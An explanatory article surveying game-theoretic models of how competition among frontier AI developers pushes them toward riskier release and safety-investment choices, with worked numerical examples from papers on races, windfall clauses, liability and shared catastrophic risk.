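# Coordinating risk-taking among competing frontier AI developers

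## Why competing developers take more risk than they would choose together

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each developer decides how much to invest in making its models more capable and in making them safe, and when to release them. The companies make these decisions separately while competing with one another. There is a small literature in economics and AI policy on whether the result is more dangerous than the companies themselves would want.

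People in the AI industry have suspected for some time that competition might push developers to take more risk. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to underinvest in safety. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), explains that a company may prefer to release only safe systems but believe it can't, because someone else will get to market first.

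The argument starts from the externality, a cost or benefit of one developer's choice that falls on others. Askell and colleagues take the example of a 2018 Volkswagen recall over a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who had bought the cars. A manufacturer that answers only to its customers will spend too little on preventing that kind of harm. In older industries, regulators, courts and well-informed buyers push much of the cost back onto the manufacturer, and this is the authors' explanation of why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety. They expected the same pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, it is hard to hold any one company liable for diffuse social harms, and a big enough disaster would cost more than a company or its insurer could pay. (They were writing when hardly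 any AI-specific regulation existed.)

Speed matters because of the first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit a developer gets by releasing before its rivals. An early entrant can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and it gets first pick of scarce hardware, data and researchers. It is unclear how large this advantage is in AI. Askell and colleagues cite business research in which latecomers often do better, since they can free-ride on the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter. Anthropic, by contrast, told investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quoted that prediction in January 2026. The same article describes how Google, once behind in language models, gained a fast-growing share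 of users, so catching up was at least possible up to then.

### A two-developer example

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each have a new model that they could release now or hold back for more safety work. The numbers here are illustrative. Each early release adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each developer 300 and people outside the two companies 3,000. If only one developer releases early, it takes 25 in profit from the other. If both do, neither gets ahead or takes profit from the other.

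Each early release creates an expected loss of 15 for A and for B (5 per cent of 300) and 150 for outsiders, whichever developer makes it. If only one developer releases early, it gains 25 and bears the expected loss of 15, for a net gain of 10. Its rival loses the 25 and bears the same 15, for a total loss of 40. If both release early, the chance of disaster rises by 10 percentage points and each has an expected loss of 30.

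| Choices | Developer A | Developer B | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A releases early, B waits | +10 | −40 | −150 |
| A waits, B releases early | −40 | +10 | −150 |
| Both release early | −30 | −30 | −300 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by releasing early and nothing by waiting. If B releases early, A loses 30 by also releasing early and 40 by waiting. Releasing early is therefore better for A by 10 whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both release early. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. Yet each developer ends up 30 worse off than if both had waited, and outsiders, who had no say, lose 300. This structure is called the prisoner's dilemma.

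The example involves three standards for the best choice. The private optimum is the choice that is best for one developer, which here is early release. The joint optimum is the choice that is best for all developers together, which here is for both to wait. The social optimum is the choice that is best for everyone, including outsiders, and here it is the same as the joint optimum.

The last two can differ. Suppose that each early release also brought in 40 of new business that came at nobody's expense. After subtracting the 30 of expected damage to the two developers, their joint gain would be 10, so they would agree to release early. Outsiders would still lose 150 each time. An agreement between developers can therefore remove the excess risk they impose on each other while leaving most of the danger to the public. It can also hurt the public directly. Askell and colleagues give the example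 of price wars, which benefit customers but which companies would love to end by agreement. Cooperation in their sense covers only the level of investment in safety, and companies still compete on everything else.

### Danger nobody pays for, and profit taken from rivals

Two things push A towards early release. A bears only 15, or one twelfth, of the 180 in expected damage that its release creates. A also counts the 25 as a gain, although B loses the same amount and the two together are no richer.

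This particular trap needs both the profit taken from the rival and the added danger. If early release took nothing from the rival, A would expect to lose 15 and gain nothing, so it would wait. If early release took the 25 but added no danger, both would release early and finish where they started. The danger each developer imposes on the other can still leave both worse off when no profit is taken from the rival, provided that early release earns something new. If it brings in 20 of new business, A comes out 5 ahead by releasing early, B reasons the same way, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had waited.

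None of these decisions depends on the outsiders' loss of 3,000. Both developers would still release early if it were 30,000. But it wouldn't take much to make A wait. If A had to compensate B for B's 15 of expected damage, its gain of 10 would become a loss of 5. A developer would also wait if it counted a tenth of the outsiders' losses as its own. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven by profit alone because that is the worst case. They don't find the assumption plausible, since the people who run, fund and staff these companies care about harm.

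The calculation above uses only averages, but many decision-makers are risk-averse, meaning they would give up some expected gain to avoid a chance of a large loss. A developer willing to give up more than 25 to cut its chance of losing 300 by 5 percentage points would hold its model back.

Actual development involves many such choices in succession, so models of it replace the single chance of disaster with a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop, at the risk of a disaster that would wipe out the profits of both. In one example, a firm's progress makes its market grow at a rate β. Progress also wins the firm a larger share of that market, which adds γ/2 to the growth of its profit when the two firms are level. A firm that assumes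 its rival will stand still wants to continue until the hazard reaches β + γ/2. But if both advance in step, each keeps half the market and neither gains the extra γ/2, so they would do best together by stopping when the hazard reaches β. With β at 0.3 and γ at 1, values used in the paper's charts, the two stopping points are hazards of 0.8 and 0.3. The whole gap comes from profit that each firm hopes to take from the other, and neither stopping point accounts for harm to outsiders.

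### Conflict of interest and failure to coordinate

In the example, A gains by releasing early even if it knows that B will wait, so even a sincere promise from B doesn't change A's best choice. Their interests conflict, and trust alone won't solve the problem.

Fudenberg and Koh instead suppose that the danger at any moment depends only on the most advanced system in existence. In the example, the first early release then adds the full 10 points to the chance of disaster and the second adds nothing. If both developers release early, each still loses 30. But a developer that releases early alone now takes 25 from its rival and bears 30 in added risk, a net loss of 5, while the rival loses 55.

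If B waits, A does best to wait. If B releases early, the danger is there anyway and A does best to follow, losing 30 instead of 55. There are now two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release early, and both developers prefer the first. If they end up in the second, they have failed to coordinate. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

If p is the probability A assigns to B's waiting, then waiting gives A −55(1 − p) on average, and early release gives −5p − 30(1 − p). Waiting is better only when p is above five sixths, so A has to be more than about 83 per cent sure that B will wait. That is a demanding standard for two companies that both want the good outcome. In the original example, no value of p is high enough to make waiting better.

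Which remedies can work depends on whether developers face a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues list five things that favour cooperation. One is confidence that others will cooperate, and the other four concern payoffs: more to gain from mutual caution, less to lose from being cautious alone, less to gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and more to lose when nobody is cautious. Confidence may be enough in a stag hunt, but a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the payoffs. This difference matters less when developers deal with each other repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect the others to retaliate later.

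The same two companies can also move from one situation to the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is small relative to the profits from progress, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the danger is large, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. In the modified example, the companies switch when the first early release adds a little over 8 percentage points to the chance of disaster, because 8.3 per cent of 300 is about 25, the amount at stake.

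Researchers disagree about which situation describes AI, and much of the debate concerns countries. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, the usual case for racing has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Racing here means developing AI as fast as possible, regardless of safety. They assign a country a payoff of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They reject this model because they think its proponents understate the risks and overstate what the winner would gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites other work that treats the race between countries as a trust dilemma from the start.

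A third possibility is that racing together is better for the racers. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the safe option can expect a payoff of 59 each over the whole game. Two who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. In this game, two players who both race do worse than two who both play safe only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is lower would see no dilemma in the players' own payoffs.

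Two chief executives described something close to the trust dilemma at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies would pause too. "I think so," he said, but he added, as quoted by Nonzero, that a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. On another panel, he told Dario Amodei of Anthropic that a slightly slower pace might be good but would take coordination. Hassabis thought that AI with the full range of human abilities was five to ten years away, while Amodei thought it could come in one or two. "I prefer your timelines," Amodei replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He said he could not slow down to match them because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable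 agreement with them would be very hard to get. He was "very confident that we can work out" the competition between himself and Hassabis.

Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* also attributes the quote "I would prefer that" to Amodei, and Fudenberg and Koh repeat the attribution. The transcripts from the Forum and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute it to Hassabis.

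These remarks are consistent with a failure to coordinate, but they don't establish one. A developer caught in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a joint pause, since 0 is better than −30. The only difference is that it would keep going once its rivals had stopped. Transformer calls the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement doesn't settle the matter either, because a developer might want enforcement to restrain cheats or merely to be sure that everyone else has stopped. And as Nonzero observes, a conditional pause is easy to endorse when nobody expects the condition to be met. The same doubt applies to later statements that year, including a July appeal in which staff of several AI companies asked Washington to support tools for pacing development (Fortune, 2026).

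Researchers can use theory to work out which combinations of profit and danger lead developers to take too much risk, and experiments to observe how people or language models behave under payoffs the experimenter has set. Evidence about the payoffs real developers face comes mostly from records of what companies have promised, released and said in public. Those records seldom show what the companies would have done if their rivals had stopped.

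## One-shot models of speed against safety

The two developers in the example above could only release early or wait. In much of the theory, each developer can instead divide a limited amount of effort between speed and safety in any proportion. It decides once, without seeing its rivals' choices, and then finds out who won and whether anything went wrong. Economists call this a one-shot game.

### A race scored by capability minus safety

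Many of these models build on a race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the race, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team also picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

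µ measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. If µ is large, a team that drops all its precautions gains little advantage over its rivals.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams choose their safety levels before they know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The reduction also makes the team's AI slightly more dangerous, which matters only if the team would have won anyway. That happens with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and the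 probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

With µ set at 1, the formula gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

More enmity makes winning worth more. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it makes the team less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, because a team in a field of five wins only one time in five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. However, extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that information about capabilities tends to increase the danger. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies,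 so the percentages illustrate the formula but are a poor guide to actual risk.

### Changing the prize

Enmity depends partly on how the winner's prize is divided, which companies could change by contract. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added this promise to Armstrong's race. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and every team, including the winner, gets some value from what the donation pays for. This makes winning less valuable and losing less harmful, so the teams behave as if their enmity were multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d is the share of a donation's value that a team regards as lost to it.

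Take the case in the table with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose d is 0.4, so that a donated pound is worth 60 pence to each team. If both promise five eighths of the prize, their effective enmity drops to 0.5 and they take every precaution. The winner now gets 0.75 and the loser 0.375, an average of 0.56. Without the promise they could expect 0.25 each, so selfish teams would agree to it.

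Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no one gives up money alone. Enforcement is the weak point, because the calculation assumes that the winner pays, and a company with that much money and power might be able to obstruct the courts.

### More firms sharing the same resources

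Armstrong's model has no budgets, whereas *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on how firms use scarce resources. The firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of getting there first. Spending on safety lowers the probability that AGI, once built, leads to "doom", but it also delays arrival. The first firm to succeed wins an enormous prize, while doom hurts every firm, whoever caused it.

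Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and conclude that splitting them among more firms increases both the industry's total speed and the probability of doom once AGI arrives. Suppose that a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total speed, and that this total is 100 units. A lone firm that adds a unit gains nothing, since it was going to be first anyway. One of two equal firms raises its chance from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. One of ten raises its chance from 10 to about 10.9 per cent, a gain nearly twice as large. More of a small firm's gain comes at the expense of its rivals, so it has more reason to move money from safety to speed.

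They also find that achieving AGI has positive expected value for a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level, but that firms race even above it. In a hypothetical race, the prize is worth 100 and each firm loses 300 if doom occurs. With two firms and a 10 per cent chance of doom, the firm that gets there first can expect 90 − 30, a gain of 60. With six firms and a 30 per cent chance, it can expect 70 − 90, a loss of 20, but its expected loss would be 90 if a rival got there first. A firm that drops out is exposed to the same catastrophe and has no chance of the prize. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that firms race "because other firms are racing."

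*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where firms choose when to invest. Under certain conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", firms rush into projects with negative expected value.

This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to trade safety for speed. However, an executive who privately thought the danger small and wanted good publicity might behave the same way.

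Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources also lower the probability of doom, but above it they raise that probability. This switch makes sense if firms care about when AGI arrives as well as who builds it. As long as AGI is worth having, firms hurry partly to enjoy it sooner. Richer firms will get there soon anyway, so they gain less from hurrying and can put a larger share of their resources into safety. Once AGI is an expected loss, firms benefit from postponing it, which holds them back a little. More resources shorten the possible delay, so this restraint weakens while the wish to be first remains.

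A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Mergers help in this model because they reverse the shift towards speed, and they may also bring the number of firms below the critical level, where more money starts to increase safety.

Commitment also helps. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its rivals slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. In the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, A released early whatever B did. Here a safer rival makes losing less frightening, so a firm has less reason to beat it. A public developer that puts safety ahead of speed can have the same effect on private firms, even though it adds a competitor. It would presumably need a real chance of winning, since private firms have little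 reason to adjust to a project that is sure to lose. The paper claims only that these policies improve welfare in some environments.

### Whose carelessness counts

One of the three authors had reached the opposite conclusion about numbers a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who each choose how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The loosest player's choice alone determines whether that happens. Each player's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, π for winning, and 0 for surviving without winning. The parameter α measures how decisive a technical lead is.

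A player that is stricter about safety than its least strict rival falls behind without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of safety, even if some care much less about winning, and the player keenest to win determines how safe that level can be. Polborn considers a case in which winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad. When α, which measures how decisive a lead is, equals 3, the formula gives a probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium of 6.7 per cent for two players and 4.5 per cent for five. When α is 30, the probability is 42 per cent for two and 32 per cent for five. The risk is highest with two players, but it depends far more on how decisive a lead is than on the number of players.

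The results differ because the two models calculate danger differently. In Armstrong's race, a team's carelessness matters only if the team wins, which becomes less likely as more teams compete. In Polborn's game, a player who goes further than the rest bears all of the added danger regardless of the number of rivals, and a small lead adds less to its chance of winning when it has many of them. A merger that took the industry from five companies to two would therefore make Armstrong's race safer and Polborn's game more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds, as Armstrong does, that danger rises with the number of companies, provided that the industry's total danger at a given level of research does not depend on how many companies share it.

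Regulators also may not be able to take the number of rivals as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), teams must invest to compete for a winner-takes-all prize, and only the most competitive take part, so the field is unlikely ever to be very large.

### Cheaper computing power

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), the effect of resources depends on the technology, rather than on the number of firms as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize worth 1, and every developer loses a fixed amount if there is a disaster.

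Performance is p = B·X_p^β, where X_p is the computing power used to improve it. Safety is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ), where X_s is the computing power used for safety and s is the odds that this developer causes no disaster. A and B measure how productive the computing power is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow as more of it is used. (This α is unrelated to Polborn's.) θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

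If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the spending doubles the output. Doubling all spending then cuts the odds of safety by 29 per cent when θ is 2, but raises them by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5. So a higher price for computing power makes a race between identical developers safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller. In 2023 there was reportedly far less research on how safety grows with computing power than on how performance does, which leaves a regulator unsure whether a tax on computing power would make the race safer or more dangerous.

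A large enough subsidy to a single developer brings the probability of disaster close to zero. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap computing power for safety. This holds only if the developer wants the prize for winning and doesn't value better performance for its own sake. With smaller subsidies, the best choice depends on how much harder safety gets as performance improves. If it gets moderately harder, it is best to help the more productive developer, because a bigger lead reduces competitive pressure, but if it gets much harder, it is best not to subsidize any developer.

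Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and the cautious developer may be unable to compensate. If the developers disagree about how hard safety is, helping the one who thinks it harder is reliably better only when the disagreement is very large and the winner alone can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues found these results by solving the game by computer for many combinations of values. They present them as robust observations about the model, not as theorems.

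### Would companies really let it get that bad?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in an unpublished article, *AI races*, that a race to the bottom on safety is unlikely. According to the article's AI-generated abstract, companies will probably not end up in an equilibrium with very low safety because all of them have better options. They could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

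Armstrong's numbers support Ord's first point. In equilibrium, two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ at 1 can each expect a payoff of 0.25. If they instead tossed a coin and the loser let the winner build the AI alone with every precaution, each team's expected payoff before the toss would double to 0.5. With five teams, drawing lots would raise each team's expected payoff fivefold, from 0.04 to 0.2.

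After the toss, the loser gets nothing if it stands aside. If it secretly re-enters the race with a safety level of 0.8, against a rival still taking every precaution, it wins about two times in three and has an expected payoff of 0.54. The bargain is therefore not an equilibrium, and the winner of the toss can foresee that the loser has a reason to break it.

The two sides can agree on the payoffs and still disagree about the outcome, because they differ on whether developers can bind themselves. Ord's alternatives need some way of holding the parties to a bargain. Armstrong and colleagues calculate what happens without one, though they acknowledge that agreements might let teams escape the equilibrium. Publishing safety research looks like the easiest of Ord's bargains to keep, since rivals can see whether a company has published and nobody has to leave the race, but it would not remove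 the reward for being first.

### Nobody gets a second move

In a one-shot game, a developer cannot hold back for as long as its rivals do and speed up if they cheat, so the game cannot represent Demis Hassabis's position at Davos that he would support a pause if everyone else paused. Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the end of a ratchet in which each team reduces its safety a little in response to the others, but they calculate only the end point. Their model therefore doesn't show how long the process would take or whether anyone could stop it partway. Jensen and colleagues list multi-period strategies as future work.

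The order of moves can matter. In Polborn's game, total recklessness by everyone is always one of the equilibria, since a player gains nothing from being careful alone. But if the players move one after another and can see earlier moves, only the safest equilibrium survives. One-shot models also leave out what developers might learn along the way, for instance from a near miss that shows the danger is greater than they thought.

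Some arguments against racing depend on reactions of this kind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which cannot happen when everyone chooses at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that respond to each other over time. These firms can pace themselves, meaning they slow capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Pacing can be an equilibrium without any contract, but only if the risk rises steeply enough as capability gets further ahead of safety. When the risk rises only gently, the firms race, and over a range in between either outcome is possible.

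## Models of when to release a new system

A developer that has finished building a system must decide when to release it. If it waits, it loses sales and perhaps market position, but it has more time for tests and may learn from a rival's release whether systems of this kind are dangerous. Models of this decision differ mainly in their assumptions about what a developer can learn by waiting and who is harmed if a release goes wrong.

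### A single firm's timing

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) begins with a model of one firm over two periods. The firm can release its system in the first period, spend the first period testing it and release it in the second, or never release it. The system is unsafe with probability λ. If it is safe, it earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period on the market and gives consumers a further benefit of C. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster in the period of its release, and the firm then withdraws it. The disaster costs society D, of which the firm pays its liability L and others bear the rest.

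Tests catch an unsafe system with probability β and never raise a false alarm, so a clean result is reassuring but doesn't prove that the system is safe. If both periods count equally, the firm can expect:

- 2(1 − λ) − λL from releasing at once
- (1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L from testing first

Testing first gives up one period's profit on a safe system, worth 1 − λ on average. It avoids the liability for flaws that the tests catch, worth λβL on average. The firm therefore prefers immediate release when 1 − λ exceeds λβL. For society, a safe period is worth 1 + C and a disaster does harm D, so immediate release is better when (1 − λ)(1 + C) exceeds λβD.

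The two conditions are the same if D/L = 1 + C. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives (D − L)/L = C/1. The harm that falls on others, divided by the firm's liability, must equal the consumers' benefit divided by the firm's profit. The firm then ignores harm and benefit to other people in the same proportion, so it ranks its options as society would.

Suppose that a system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and that tests catch 80 per cent of unsafe systems. Consumers gain 3 for every 1 of profit, and a disaster costs society 60. Society can expect 1.2 from immediate release and 2.4 from testing first. What the firm does depends on its liability:

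| Firm's liability | Release at once | Test first | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.78 | Release at once |
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Test first |
| 60 | −4.2 | −0.3 | Never release |

At a liability of 15, both of the firm's payoffs are a quarter of society's. A liability of 6 leads the firm to release too early. If the firm had to pay for the whole disaster, it would bear all of the harm but keep only a quarter of the benefit, so it would shelve a system that society wants, even after a clean test.

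To set the right liability, a court or regulator would have to know both the size of a possible disaster and the value of the system to its users. For frontier AI, nobody has good figures for either. The firm must also be able to pay. In this example, no liability rule can produce the right timing if a quarter of the damage exceeds everything the firm owns. Askell and colleagues raised this problem about very large disasters.

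When the periods are weighted equally, a firm whose tests catch fewer than half of unsafe systems either releases at once or not at all, and never waits for the test results. Release is itself a perfect test in this model, and the firm can stop the damage by withdrawing the system. If it couldn't, early release would lose its value as an experiment.

### Two firms whose systems may share a flaw

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. Developers use similar methods and often build on the same few models, so the two firms' systems may resemble each other, and a flaw in one makes a flaw in the other more likely. Each firm keeps its test results private, but both can see how a released system behaves.

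Two firms that release in the same period split the market, and each pays half the usual liability if its system is unsafe. A firm that releases early and alone has the market to itself in the first period. If its system turns out to be safe, it also keeps more than half of the market when its rival releases in the second period.

In a worked case, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe. Tests are perfect, liability equals one period's profit for a firm with the whole market, and an early firm keeps 80 per cent of the market in the second period. The model's payoffs are then as follows:

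- If both release early, there is a 45 per cent chance that each earns half the market twice, for a total of 1, and a 55 per cent chance that each pays 0.5. The average is 0.175.
- If both test first, there is a 45 per cent chance that each earns half the market once. The average is 0.225.
- If one releases early and the other waits, the early firm has a 45 per cent chance of earning 1 and then 0.8, and a 55 per cent chance of paying 1. Its average is 0.26.
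- The firm that waits has a 45 per cent chance of earning the remaining 0.2, which averages 0.09.

Each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. If the other waits, releasing early yields 0.26 instead of 0.225, and if the other releases early, it yields 0.175 instead of 0.09. Both therefore release early and get 0.175 each, though each would get 0.225 if both waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Because the tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from early release that they could not have learned safely.

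Whether firms release early depends on how much of the market an early firm keeps. Above about 72 per cent, early release is the better choice whatever the rival does. Below about 61 per cent, both firms wait. Between these thresholds, a firm wants to release early only if its rival does, so the firms are in a stag hunt with two equilibria: both wait or both release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the bad equilibrium, in which both release early, to fear of missing out.

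Firms are more likely to release prematurely when their systems are similar. Releasing first gives a firm an advantage in the second period only if both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to compete with. The chance that both are safe is 45 per cent if the systems are always safe or unsafe together, but only about 20 per cent if their safety is independent. With independent systems and an 80 per cent share for the early firm, the example changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

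This result depends heavily on the assumption that two firms that release together split the liability. A rival's early release therefore reduces what a firm would owe if it also released early. If each firm instead paid the full liability of 1 for its own unsafe system, two early releases would leave each firm with −0.10. A firm whose rival had released early would then do better to wait and collect 0.09.

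### Waiting for the other firm to find out

Competition can also lead to too little early release, at least from the firms' point of view. Suppose that the systems are still either all safe or all unsafe, but the probability that they are unsafe is 60 per cent, tests catch only 75 per cent of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases early keeps only 60 per cent of the market.

| Each firm's expected payoff | Premature release | Too little early release |
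|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Both test first | 0.225 | 0.069 |
| Releases early, rival waits | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Waits, rival releases early | 0.09 | 0.16 |

When tests miss some flaws that a release would reveal, the two firms would do best together by releasing early. But a firm can learn about those flaws without taking the risk itself by watching its rival's release. Its payoff is 0.16 if it waits while the rival releases, and 0.10 if both release. If the rival waits, the firm gets 0.04 by releasing alone and 0.069 by waiting too. Waiting is better in either case, so both firms wait and each gets 0.069 instead of the 0.10 it would get if both released early.

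Which distortion can occur depends on the level of risk. Choi and colleagues set liability equal to one period's profit and give both periods equal weight. For an early firm that keeps 80 per cent of the market, their conditions give four ranges:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | What competition can do |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Nothing: both firms release early, as they would by agreement |
| 50% to about 62% | Cause premature release |
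| About 62% to 73% | Cause too little early release |
| Above 73% | Nothing: neither firm releases early, with or without an agreement |

Whether a distortion occurs in the middle two ranges depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are. The results in the table also depend on firms settling on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they settle on the worse one, fear of missing out can cause premature release in the third range as well.

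The percentages in this example are high only because a disaster costs the firm so little; no company would knowingly sell a product with a 50 per cent chance of disaster. The range in which competition can distort timing starts at a probability of 1/(1 + L), where L is the firm's loss from a disaster as a multiple of one period's profit. Above that threshold, an early release would lose money in its first period. If a disaster cost the firm 99 times a period's profit, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

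The second distortion may not harm the public. If a disaster would be very costly to society and both periods count about equally, society prefers that neither firm release early. Firms that wait to learn from each other then do what the public wants, though for selfish reasons. Premature release, by contrast, harms both the firms and the public.

Choi and colleagues propose to correct liability first, so that the firms' joint interest matches society's, and then to reduce the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems. They suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and better access to computing power and data for academic researchers. Open-weight models may weaken a leader's hold on the market, but their developers can't recall downloaded copies, and the paper's analysis assumes that firms can limit damage by withdrawing a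 system. Where governments cannot change the structure of the market, Choi and colleagues see a case for direct rules on risky releases, such as the European Union's AI Act. In their analysis, firms can delay a system but cannot spend money to make it safer.

### A disaster that strikes both developers

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits loses nothing if its rival causes a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025), by contrast, two players compete to deploy AGI, and both lose D if a disaster occurs, whoever caused it. The paper is mainly about the United States and China, though the algebra would be the same for two companies.

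AGI is worth V if it works, and the probability that it is safe is π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and leaves the second a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

- First mover: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second mover: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines include the same expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player therefore prefers to move first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

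A lone developer would compare deploying with doing nothing, so it would deploy only if the first mover's payoff was positive, which happens when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). A planner who added up both players' payoffs would count the disaster once for each player and wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

In a hypothetical race, deployment costs 10, the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, and the second mover gets nothing. The lowest value of AGI at which each would deploy is then:

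| Who decides | Disaster costs each player 100 | Disaster costs each player 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing developer | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Lone developer | 22.2 | 122.2 |
| Planner for both players | 33.3 | 233.3 |

The "suicide region" lies between the first two rows. If AGI is worth 15 and a disaster means a loss of 100, the first mover can expect to lose 6.5 and the second mover 10, so each player would rather be first. A worse disaster raises the other two thresholds but not the racing threshold, which widens the region. The planner's threshold is based only on the two players' payoffs. If they are companies, it is the best threshold for them jointly, and counting harm to outsiders would make the socially optimal threshold higher still.

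The disaster cancels out only because the second mover's payoff is calculated as if the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with an equally unsafe system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the player would compare a loss of 6.5 with zero and wait. The paper's contrast is with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike may keep the peace, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike.

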